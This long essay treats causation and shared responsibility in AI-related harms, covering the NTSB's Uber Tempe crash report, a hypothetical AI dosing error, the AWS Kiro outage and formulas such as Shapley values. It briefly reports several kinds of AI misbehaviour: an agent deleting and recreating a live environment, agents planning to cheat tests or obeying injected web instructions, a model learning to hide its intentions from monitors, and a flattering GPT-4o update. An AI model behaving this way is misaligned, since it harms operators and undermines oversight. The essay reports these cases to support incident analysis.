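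New York's legislature tried to write a rule for human interveners into the RAISE Act, its law on the most capable AI models. The version that it passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, brought about in certain ways. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only under three conditions:

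- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The clause combined conditions that correspond roughly to factual cause, scope of liability and fault, three findings that a court would normally make separately. The word "probable" would also have caused trouble. If a developer foresees a one in ten thousand chance that somebody will use its model in an attack, that may be ample reason for precautions, even though the attack is improbable.

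The clause now seems to be only of historical interest, because the 2026 amendments rebuilt the Act to follow California's SB 53. That law's definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm and has no separate rule for intervening people.

### The facts likely to decide these cases

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Older cases give some idea of which facts will matter most.

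Warning signs visible to the company are probably the most important factor, because they bear on both foreseeability and duty. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A judge then ordered the company to keep it locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If a company restored such an account and the man then used it to plan an attack, the company would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Without such signs, courts sometimes reject claims. In school districts' litigation against social media companies, the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* allowed most of the negligence theories but rejected some that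 relied on "non-foreseeable intervening conduct".

Courts will also distinguish encouragement from information. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to the contest. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), by contrast, an appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It found that the lyrics were not a call to immediate action and that the suicide was not a foreseeable result of releasing the records.

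A chatbot that only states facts is more like the record, or a library book. One that urges a user to go through with a plan is more like the contest. It is worse in one respect, because the station broadcast to everybody, while the chatbot responds to what this user has just written. Encouragement also makes factual cause easier to prove, because a user can often find the same facts elsewhere but may have nobody else who would approve of the plan.

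The user's vulnerability can help either side. It makes the user's choice less free and, if the company knew about the vulnerability, more foreseeable. But a vulnerable user is also more likely to have come to harm without the chatbot. Suppose that harmful replies raise the risk of serious self-harm from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 among users with no known difficulties, and from 20% to 25% among users in crisis. If there is no confounding, the probability that the replies were necessary for the harm is at least 75% for an injured user in the first group, and at least 20% for one in the second.

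Yet the replies injure an extra 500 people in every 10,000 in the second group, compared with 3 in the first. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to take care with users in the second group, whose families will find causation hardest to prove from group rates. Those families will need evidence about the individual, such as a plan that first appeared during the conversations, or a counselling appointment that the person cancelled after a reply advised against it.

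## How should an investigation report state several causes, none of them sufficient?

An investigation report should name each condition that made a difference to the harm, explain how, and state how strong the evidence is. It should single one out as "the cause" only if it explains the basis for that choice. Transport investigators have long investigated accidents with several necessary causes, and one of their best-known reports concerns a self-driving car.

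### Why investigators keep causes apart from blame

A court examines an accident to decide who should pay for it, while a safety investigator wants to prevent the next one. Investigators also depend on evidence from people who may have made mistakes and who will say less if they expect to be punished.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) states at the front that the board does not assign fault or blame, and that federal law prohibits the use of any part of such a report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Litigants can still use the separate factual reports by the board's investigators, which contain no conclusions about the cause.

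NHS England guidance, cited in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), tells investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame and liability. The paper objects that nobody can explain how an injury came about without talking about causes, and that it is enough to make clear that someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it. The objection seems right, since "contributing factor" is also a causal term. The paper also warns against scapegoating the person closest to the harm, who in AI incidents is typically the one supposed to supervise the system.

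### Probable cause and contributing factor

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. In the board's reports, the probable cause is the condition, or combination of conditions, that the board judges from the available evidence to be the main explanation for the accident. A contributing factor is another condition that helped cause it.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents, defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. This is weaker than the but-for test, because a condition can qualify even if the accident might well have happened without it.

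### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's data and cameras allowed the NTSB to reconstruct the last six seconds:

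| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle that will stay out of the car's lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
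| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software detected the pedestrian in time but never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

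Uber had designed its own software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable.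 But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the system also either avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

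Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. Arizona did not require a company testing with an operator on board to submit a safety plan. The pedestrian had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the board thought had possibly impaired her judgement.

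### What the board's ranking rests on

The board decided that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, had failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and the state's insufficient oversight. The board's findings include the disabled Volvo brakes and the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian, but its statement of the causes covers them only indirectly, under risk assessment.

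This ranking does not follow from the but-for test. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and so would the Volvo braking system. There would also have been no crash if the pedestrian had used a crosswalk. Uber also reported a simulation of the crash in which its software from six months later recognised her as a pedestrian, braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. At least four conditions were therefore probably necessary, but the probable cause includes only one. The state's part is harder to test, because nobody knows whether a compulsory safety plan would have changed what Uber did.

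The operator's role is probably the best explanation for the ranking, since Uber had made her the last safeguard and her job was to watch the road. The order of events does not explain it either, because the software suppressed braking after she had looked down. Nor does rule-breaking, because the pedestrian was also breaking the law. The operator's role is a reasonable basis for a ranking, but using it means judging what she ought to have done, which comes close to the finding of fault that the board says it does not make.

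The board's own evidence also weakens the ranking. The board called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was predictable apart from the exact time and place. If a company should expect a person in this position to become distracted, it is odd to treat the distraction as the main explanation and the company's failure to prepare for it as secondary.

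In other cases, the board has ranked similar conditions differently. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, it listed as a contributing factor the design of the driver-assistance system, which let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. After a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in 2018, the board included the same kind of design flaw in the probable cause.

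In the Tempe case, the ranking of causes had little effect on what the board recommended. It made six recommendations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. All six concern how companies and governments manage the risks of testing, and none is addressed to operators, so the contributing factors were more useful than the probable cause for preventing another crash.

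In a more recent crash, the automation may not have been a cause at all. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026), the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If so, the software probably did not cause the car's speed. An investigator would still want to know why he pressed the pedal and whether he misunderstood what the car was doing.

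### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known picture of accidents with several causes, comparing an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Usually a later slice stops a danger that has passed through an earlier one, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", which are mistakes by the people directly involved or failures of the equipment they use. Others are "latent conditions", which managers or designers may have created long before the accident.

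The Swiss cheese model suits insufficient causes because no single hole is enough to cause an accident. In the dosing case, the wrong output and the omitted check are active failures, and the disabled alarm is a latent condition. Suppose the AI model gives a tenfold dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers, doctors skip the check 1 time in 5, and the alarm is off 1 day in 20. If these failures were independent, an average of 1 answer in 100,000 would lead to an overdose. While the alarm is off, the rate would be 1 in 5,000.

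In practice, the holes often depend on each other. The Tempe report cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Suppose the developer makes the model ten times more accurate, so doctors stop checking it. With the alarm off, the overdose rate falls only from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. An investigator who draws the slices as separate barriers can easily miss this dependence, and the picture doesn't show why the holes were there.

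### Leveson's STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an approach that concentrates on those reasons. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators control companies, companies control their staff, and staff control machines, each by giving instructions and receiving feedback. Accidents happen when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating an accident in this way:

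1. Describe the loss and the limits that should have prevented it.
2. Map who or what was supposed to control each part of the system, and what feedback they received.
3. For each controller, find out what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given what it knew.
4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend changes to the controls.

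An accident can then have causes even though nothing broke. In Tempe, the driving system recorded no sensor or system failures. It held back the brakes and relied on the operator, as Uber had designed it to do, but it didn't alert her until a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. An investigator looking only for faulty parts or careless people would pay little attention to the delay, but CAST treats it as missing feedback between two controllers.

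In the dosing case, an investigator using CAST would ask why the pharmacy switched its alarm off. The pharmacists may have been getting dozens of false warnings a day, and may have thought the alarm unnecessary because doctors had to check every dose. If so, telling doctors to be more careful would leave most of the problem in place.

However, CAST does not show which weak controls contributed to the harm. Uber's division applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and never tested this operator, even after the crash. This was a weak control, but the board found no sign that drugs had impaired her, so there is no reason to think it contributed. Investigators therefore still need the but-for or NESS test to separate the causes from the other failings they find.

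### The case against a single root cause

Many organisations ask investigators for the "root cause" of an incident, which suggests a chain of events with one starting point, but any chain can be traced further back. The alarm was off because it gave too many false warnings. It gave them because nobody had adjusted it, perhaps because the hospital had cut the job of the person who used to. Nothing in the facts marks one of these causes as the root. Investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar, something they can fix or somebody they can blame.

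The dosing case also has three causal chains, leading back from the output, the check and the alarm. Choosing a root cause in one chain doesn't address the other two, and a hospital that only replaces the model will still have a disabled alarm when a doctor misplaces a decimal point. Writing about healthcare in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues similarly argue that the name itself encourages people to expect one cause or a few.

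Defenders of root cause analysis can reply that, despite its name, it often identifies several roots. Sometimes one earlier condition does lead to several later ones. The NTSB, for example, attributed all three of Uber's contributing failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. "Common cause" would be a better name for such a condition, because it doesn't imply that there are no other causes. In the Uber crash, another cause was the pedestrian's presence in the road, which did not result from the company's safety culture.

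The term has nevertheless entered AI regulation. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not described how to do one.

### Incidents involving AI agents

Investigators of AI incidents have few established methods to follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". It cites Mylius (2024), who used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that connects conditions with "and" and "or", so the rule H = (M and C and A) or Y can be drawn as a small one. The format suits insufficient causes because it shows which conditions had to occur together. But investigators still have to test the causes that a language model infers from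 a report, for example by replaying the agent's run.

Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme for AI agents, which draws on how accident investigators trace a chain from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. The table applies their three types of factor to a version of the dosing case in which an agent places the order itself.

| Type of factor | What it covers | Possible example | Useful records |
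|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the code connecting the model to its tools | The system prompt doesn't tell the agent to consult the handbook | System documentation, and access to the system for tests |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | The handbook page contains a misprint | Inputs, outside documents and details of each tool |
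| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent fails to notice that the dose is ten times the usual one | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |

These factors are compatible explanations of the same harm. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues say these errors arise from system and contextual factors. An investigator who finds a reasoning error should therefore ask what produced it.

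A model's behaviour can also have several causes within the system, none of them sufficient alone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that a combination of training changes was responsible, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. If that is right, testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

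The agent's written reasoning can show that the agent planned to cheat on a test, or how a malicious instruction on a web page misled it. But Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide its intentions. So if no bad plan appears in the log, that is only weak evidence that the agent had none.

The scheme is designed to explain what the agent did, so its main categories have no obvious place for a doctor who skipped a check or a manager who disabled an alarm. An investigator should use it for the agent's part of the incident and a method like CAST for the surrounding organisation.

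### "User error, not AI error"

In a dispute over an outage at Amazon, people treated two necessary causes as alternatives. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending failed in one region. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption and said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

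Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It said that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with manual work. It stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied that a second incident had affected AWS. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence". Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In the rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

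If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the agent's decision and the excessive permissions. With normal permissions, Kiro would have needed approval to delete the environment, and a more cautious decision would have left the environment in place despite the excessive permissions. The lack of a second person to review the change was probably a third condition, since Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that even Amazon's own Kiro users did not always have its code reviewed.

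Amazon's point that any tool could have caused such an outage is about outages in general, so it has the same weakness as the developer's claim that the overdose "could have happened without any AI". To show that this outage would have happened without Kiro's decision, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same task and permissions would also have deleted the environment. With that evidence, "coincidence" would be a fair description.

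Amazon had good reason to tighten permissions first, because tighter permissions protect a system from careless engineers, faulty scripts and AI agents alike. But the best cause to fix first may not be the only cause, and a company that records the incident as "not AI" has less reason to investigate why its agent selected deletion as the solution. The opposite headline, that AI caused the outage, is just as incomplete, because it leaves out the people who gave the agent its permissions.

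Amazon later issued a statement describing an incident even closer to the dosing case. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates the statement to 11 March 2026. It addressed outages on Amazon's shopping site, and Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems had let a user error have a broader effect than it should have.

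The statement was a response to reports that AI-written code had caused the outages, and its denial of that may be correct. But its account of the causes contradicts itself. It describes a wrong output, a person who relied on it and a safeguard that failed to contain the mistake, then excludes the output as a cause. An accurate finding would have included all three and added the outdated wiki as the probable source of the wrong advice.

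### A model finding for the dosing case

A finding can include several causes without being long or vague. In the example below, the investigator has the model's log, the order record, the patient's blood tests and the doctor's earlier prescriptions. The finding does not assign fault or apportion the loss.

> The hospital's language model gave a dose ten times too high, and the doctor prescribed it unchanged. The overdose reached the patient only because the doctor also omitted the required independent check and somebody had switched off the pharmacy's dose alarm. The records leave almost no doubt that these events happened and that the overdose caused the injury. A completed check or a working alarm would have prevented the harm. A correct answer from the model very likely would have too, since the doctor had prescribed the correct dose from memory 30 times before. A working alarm was the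 most valuable single safeguard, because it would have blocked the same overdose whatever the source of the error.

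## Can shares of responsibility be calculated?

Several formulas assign numbers to the causes of a harm, but they measure different things and so give different results. In the dosing case, the overdose required the model's wrong output, the omitted check and the disabled alarm. One well-known formula gives each cause a score of 1, and another gives each a third. If a misprinted table also supplies the same wrong dose, the model's output gets a half, a quarter or a twelfth, depending on the formula. None of these numbers depends on whether anybody was at fault.

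### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, yet each was a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows an investigator to suppose that other votes had gone differently. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive. Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that would distinguish these cases, and they defined the degree of responsibility of a cause as:

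1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more vote could change the result, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, nobody else has to switch, so each winning vote has a degree of 1.

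In the dosing case, removing M alone prevents the overdose, so k is 0 and the degree of M is 1. The same is true of C and A. The three degrees correctly add up to 3, because the formula measures how close each cause came to making the difference by itself. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

If the doctor also read the misprinted table (T), then H = (M or T) and C and A. Removing M now prevents the overdose only if we also correct the table. Because M needs this one additional change, its degree is 1/2, and the same is true of T. C and A keep a degree of 1, because a completed check or a working alarm would still have prevented the overdose.

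The result is less clear when the doctor would have opened the table only if the model had given no answer. The unread table gets 0. M gets 1 if we can hold fixed the fact that she never opened the table. But that means imagining a doctor who has no figure from the model and still ignores the table, which contradicts what we know about her. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty in the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks, and accept that an investigator might rule out such a supposition as unreasonable, which would halve M's score to 1/2.

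### The Shapley value

An investigator who needs shares that add up to the whole loss can use the Shapley value. This method from cooperative game theory was designed to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each adds. Legal theorists have applied it to wrongdoers who cause a loss together.

Investigators can calculate a cause's Shapley value by imagining the causes arriving one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one cause completes a sufficient set and makes the harm certain. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, a cause's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which that cause completes the set.

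Three causes can arrive in six orders: MCA, MAC, CMA, CAM, AMC and ACM. The harm requires all three, so it occurs only when the last one arrives. Each cause comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a 1/3 share of responsibility.

With the misprinted table, there are four causes, which can arrive in 24 orders. M completes the set only if C and A have already arrived and T has not, so M must come third and T last. This happens in two orders (CAMT and ACMT), which gives M a share of 2/24, or 1/12. T gets 1/12 for the same reason. C completes the set in the six orders where it comes last and in the four where it comes third, after A and one of the wrong figures. Its share is therefore 10/24, or 5/12, and A has the same share.

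The Shapley value differs between some cases that have the same degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second may reasonably feel less responsible. The Shapley value, which they mention as a possible refinement, assigns the whole result to the first voter and a hundredth of it to the second.

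But it has odd consequences of its own. The misprint reduces the share of the model's output from 1/3 to 1/12, although the output was just as wrong and the doctor relied on it just as much. The misprint also raises the combined share of the omitted check and the disabled alarm from 2/3 to 5/6, so the hospital would pay more because of someone else's printing error.

The calculation also gives the same result whether or not the doctor read the table. If she would have opened it only when the model gave no answer, the same combinations of conditions lead to an overdose, so the unread table still gets 1/12. An investigator has to remove the conditions that were not causes before calculating Shapley values.

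### Who writes the list of causes

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the causes. If the developer and the hospital each count as one cause, they get half each. If the hospital's two failures count separately, the model's share drops to a third. If the nurse should also have noticed the strange dose, and would then have stopped it, her failure to notice is a fourth necessary condition and the model's share drops to a quarter.

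The model and the overdose are the same in all these calculations. A developer who wants a small share therefore has a reason to find as many failures at the hospital as possible, and the hospital has a reason to describe them all as one lapse. The degree of responsibility avoids this problem, since M has a degree of 1 on all three lists, but only because it doesn't divide responsibility into shares.

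Neither calculation takes fault into account. The numbers would be the same if the publisher of the table had followed the best research available, or if the pharmacy had disabled the alarm on the manufacturer's instructions, though these facts might be decisive in court.

Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which takes account of what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility of the person's action, averaged over the situations they considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

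In the doctor's case, suppose again that the model gives a tenfold dose in 1 of 1,000 answers and that the alarm is off 1 day in 20. If she knows these rates and the two failures are independent, her degree of blame for skipping the check is 1 in 20,000. If she knows that the alarm is off today, it is 1 in 1,000. These figures measure how likely her omission was to be decisive. Whether skipping the check was acceptable also depends on how bad an overdose is, how long a check takes and what the hospital's rules require.

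Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a doctor should have known than about what the doctor believed. In their example, a doctor gives a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor would have learned from the medical literature and a blood-pressure test. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody first has to decide what the doctor had a duty to find out.

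### Does causing come in degrees?

In most legal cases, a defendant is either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss.

One of his examples shows how such degrees could work. Drunkenness gives the effect a probability of 0.9, and a rainstorm gives it a probability of 0.2. According to *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), which corrects two reversed equations in the article, the drunkenness contributed about 0.82 and the rainstorm about 0.18, which are the two probabilities divided by their sum, 1.1. The cause that came closer to being enough for the effect gets the larger share.

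One objection is that if every cause was necessary, as M, C and A were, all were equally indispensable, so there is nothing to divide. A defender of degrees can reply that some causes may still have come closer than others to being sufficient.

We can test that reply with the rates used above, adding that doctors skip the check 1 time in 5. Given a wrong output, and leaving the other two conditions to chance, the probability of an overdose is 1 in 100. Given a disabled alarm it is 1 in 5,000, and given an omitted check it is 1 in 20,000. Dividing each probability by the total gives nearly 98% to the wrong output, 2% to the disabled alarm and 0.5% to the omitted check. (If we instead suppose that the other two conditions were absent, all three probabilities are zero and we can't calculate shares at all.)

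A measure of this kind assigns smaller shares of responsibility to more common failures. The omitted check gets the smallest share because doctors omit checks so often. If the developer made the model ten times more accurate, the developer's share of responsibility for any remaining overdose would rise to 99.8%. There would be fewer overdoses to pay for, but it is hard to see why improving the product should increase the developer's share of the blame for each one.

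Carolina Sartorio has argued that causation has no degrees, using cases where two ways of measuring it conflict. Her *More of a Cause?* (2020) compares two assassins whose bullets were each enough to kill the victim with two whose bullets were both needed. The first pair contributed more if contribution depends on how close each shot came to being sufficient, but the second pair contributed more if it depends on how close each shot came to being necessary. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* makes the same argument and concludes that no principle can settle which criterion is right.

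Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, extend the argument. Suppose one co-author had the idea without which there would have been no paper, another put in most of the hours, and another wrote most of the words. Each contributed most by some measure. Different measures may matter for different purposes, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the revisions. Calling one measure "the" degree of causation adds nothing and wrongly suggests that it matters most for every purpose.

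Baron and colleagues accept that people can reasonably bear unequal responsibility, and propose basing each party's share directly on whichever quantity justifies the difference. That is sometimes the amount of harm each party caused, as when one company pollutes a lake more than another, and sometimes the degree of negligence. In one of their examples, one director loses a company a million dollars through a mild, common lapse, while another loses it a hundred thousand through outrageous carelessness. If negligence is what matters, the second director is more liable for the company's bankruptcy despite having lost less.

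This seems the right approach for AI incidents too. If the doctor would otherwise have prescribed a threefold dose from memory, an expert can divide the harm itself by estimating how much worse the model's answer made the patient's kidney damage. But if the injury would not have happened without all three of M, C and A, no part of the kidney failure can be attributed to any one of them alone. Investigators who report percentages in such a case should state what they are percentages of, whether that is negligence, added risk or the cost of the precautions each party neglected.

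### Replacing a part with its specification

Engineers can sometimes measure more than whether a harm occurred. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026) propose a method that a manufacturer and its suppliers could write into their contracts. It needs a specification of what each component should output and a definition of the states that count as failure.

In their simplest example, an automatic braking system has a speedometer, a radar and a control unit. The control unit multiplies the speed by a radar reading that rises as an obstacle gets closer, and then adds a constant. When all three values are 10, the correct braking force is 10 × 10 + 10, or 110. But the speedometer and the radar each read 10 too high, and the control unit adds 10 too much, so the actual force is 20 × 20 + 10 + 10, or 420. A force of 250 or more counts as a failure because the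 brakes' actuators can't tolerate it.

The investigator replaces each component with its specification and recalculates:

| Component repaired | Braking force | Still a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | Yes |
| Speedometer | 220 | No |
| Radar | 220 | No |
| Control unit | 410 | Yes |

The speedometer and the radar were therefore both causes. The control unit was faulty but not a cause, so its supplier pays nothing.

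When no single repair is enough to end the failure, the investigator looks for the smallest sets of components whose joint repair would end it. For each component in such a set, the investigator repairs the others and measures how far inside the failure region the system remains, which is the distance that repairing the component itself would remove. The investigator averages these distances over all the sets that contain the component, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

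A second example adds a braking coefficient, which should be 10 but is 18. The final unit now uses the largest of the three pairwise products of speed, radar reading and coefficient, and again adds 10 too much. The force is still 420. Repairing the speedometer or the radar alone reduces it to 380, repairing the coefficient alone leaves it at 420, and repairing the final unit alone reduces it to 410. Repairing any two of the speedometer, radar and coefficient ends the failure.

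To find the speedometer's share, we repair the radar alone, which leaves the force 130 above the limit, and then the coefficient alone, which leaves it 170 above. The speedometer gets the average, 150, and so does the radar. The coefficient gets 130, because repairing either the speedometer or the radar leaves the force 130 above the limit. The total is 430, so the speedometer and the radar each get about 35%, the coefficient gets about 30%, and the final unit gets nothing. The coefficient's share is smaller because its error was smaller.

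This advantage over formulas that only count causes disappears when a single repair is enough to end the failure. Every component whose repair alone would end it gets the same share, however small its error. In the first example, suppose that the actuators could tolerate any force below 415. Repairing the control unit alone would then end the failure, and its supplier would owe a third of the loss, the same as the suppliers whose errors caused nearly all the damage. With a limit of 405, the control unit's supplier would owe nothing. Because the shares can depend this much on the limit, suppliers who sign such a contract should check carefully how it defines failure.

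Applied to the original dosing case, the method gives M, C and A a third each, like the Shapley value. With the misprinted table, the smallest sets are C alone, A alone, and M and T together. Correcting the table leaves the overdose as large as before, so the model gets full credit for the remaining distance, and the same is true in reverse. All four causes get a quarter. The three measures now disagree:

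| Measure | M | T | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Method of Aryan and colleagues | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Aryan and colleagues tested their method against Shapley values on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components, with 1,000 systems of each size. They added up the differences between the two sets of shares, for a maximum possible total of 2. The two methods gave the same shares in at least three quarters of the systems. When they considered sets of up to three components, the total difference exceeded 0.4 in none of the smallest systems and in about 7% of those with 13 or 14 components. With sets of up to two, it exceeded 0.4 in 18% of the ten-component systems. (The paper calls these percentages "p-values", but they are the proportion of systems with large disagreements, meaning totals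 above 0.4.) The dosing case with the misprinted table would be one of the large disagreements, with a total difference of 0.67.

The method's main benefit is speed. An exact Shapley calculation for 30 components has to consider about a billion combinations, but there are only 4,525 sets of up to three components. Agreement with the Shapley value shows that the faster method can often replace the slower one, but it doesn't show that either one produces fair shares.

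The method also requires a specification, which limits where it can be used. A drug handbook provides the answer the model should have given, and Aryan and colleagues extend the method to specifications that allow a range of values, which would suit a range of safe doses. But there is no agreed rule for what a chatbot should have written to a distressed user at a particular point in a long conversation. A contract between a developer and a hospital also can't bind the patient, who never signed it.

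### Finding the responsible agent

When several AI agents work together, an investigator may first need to know which of them contributed to a failure. The usual automated method is to give a language model the log and ask it to identify the agent responsible. Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best methods of this kind were tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed multi-agent tasks, and identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

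The benchmark is also based on the assumption that each failure has one decisive culprit. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a duty to supervise or verify the work had stayed silent during the decisive error but was not labelled as the culprit. Labelling the dosing case this way would identify the model as the culprit and leave out the omitted check.

Audita is their alternative. It has four stages:

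1. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system seals these messages into a record, so that later changes are detectable.
2. After a harm, the software checks whether the effect of each command actually reached the outcome, and discards the commands whose effect did not.
3. It grades the remaining causes with a version of the degree of responsibility. Omissions count if the agent had a registered duty to act.
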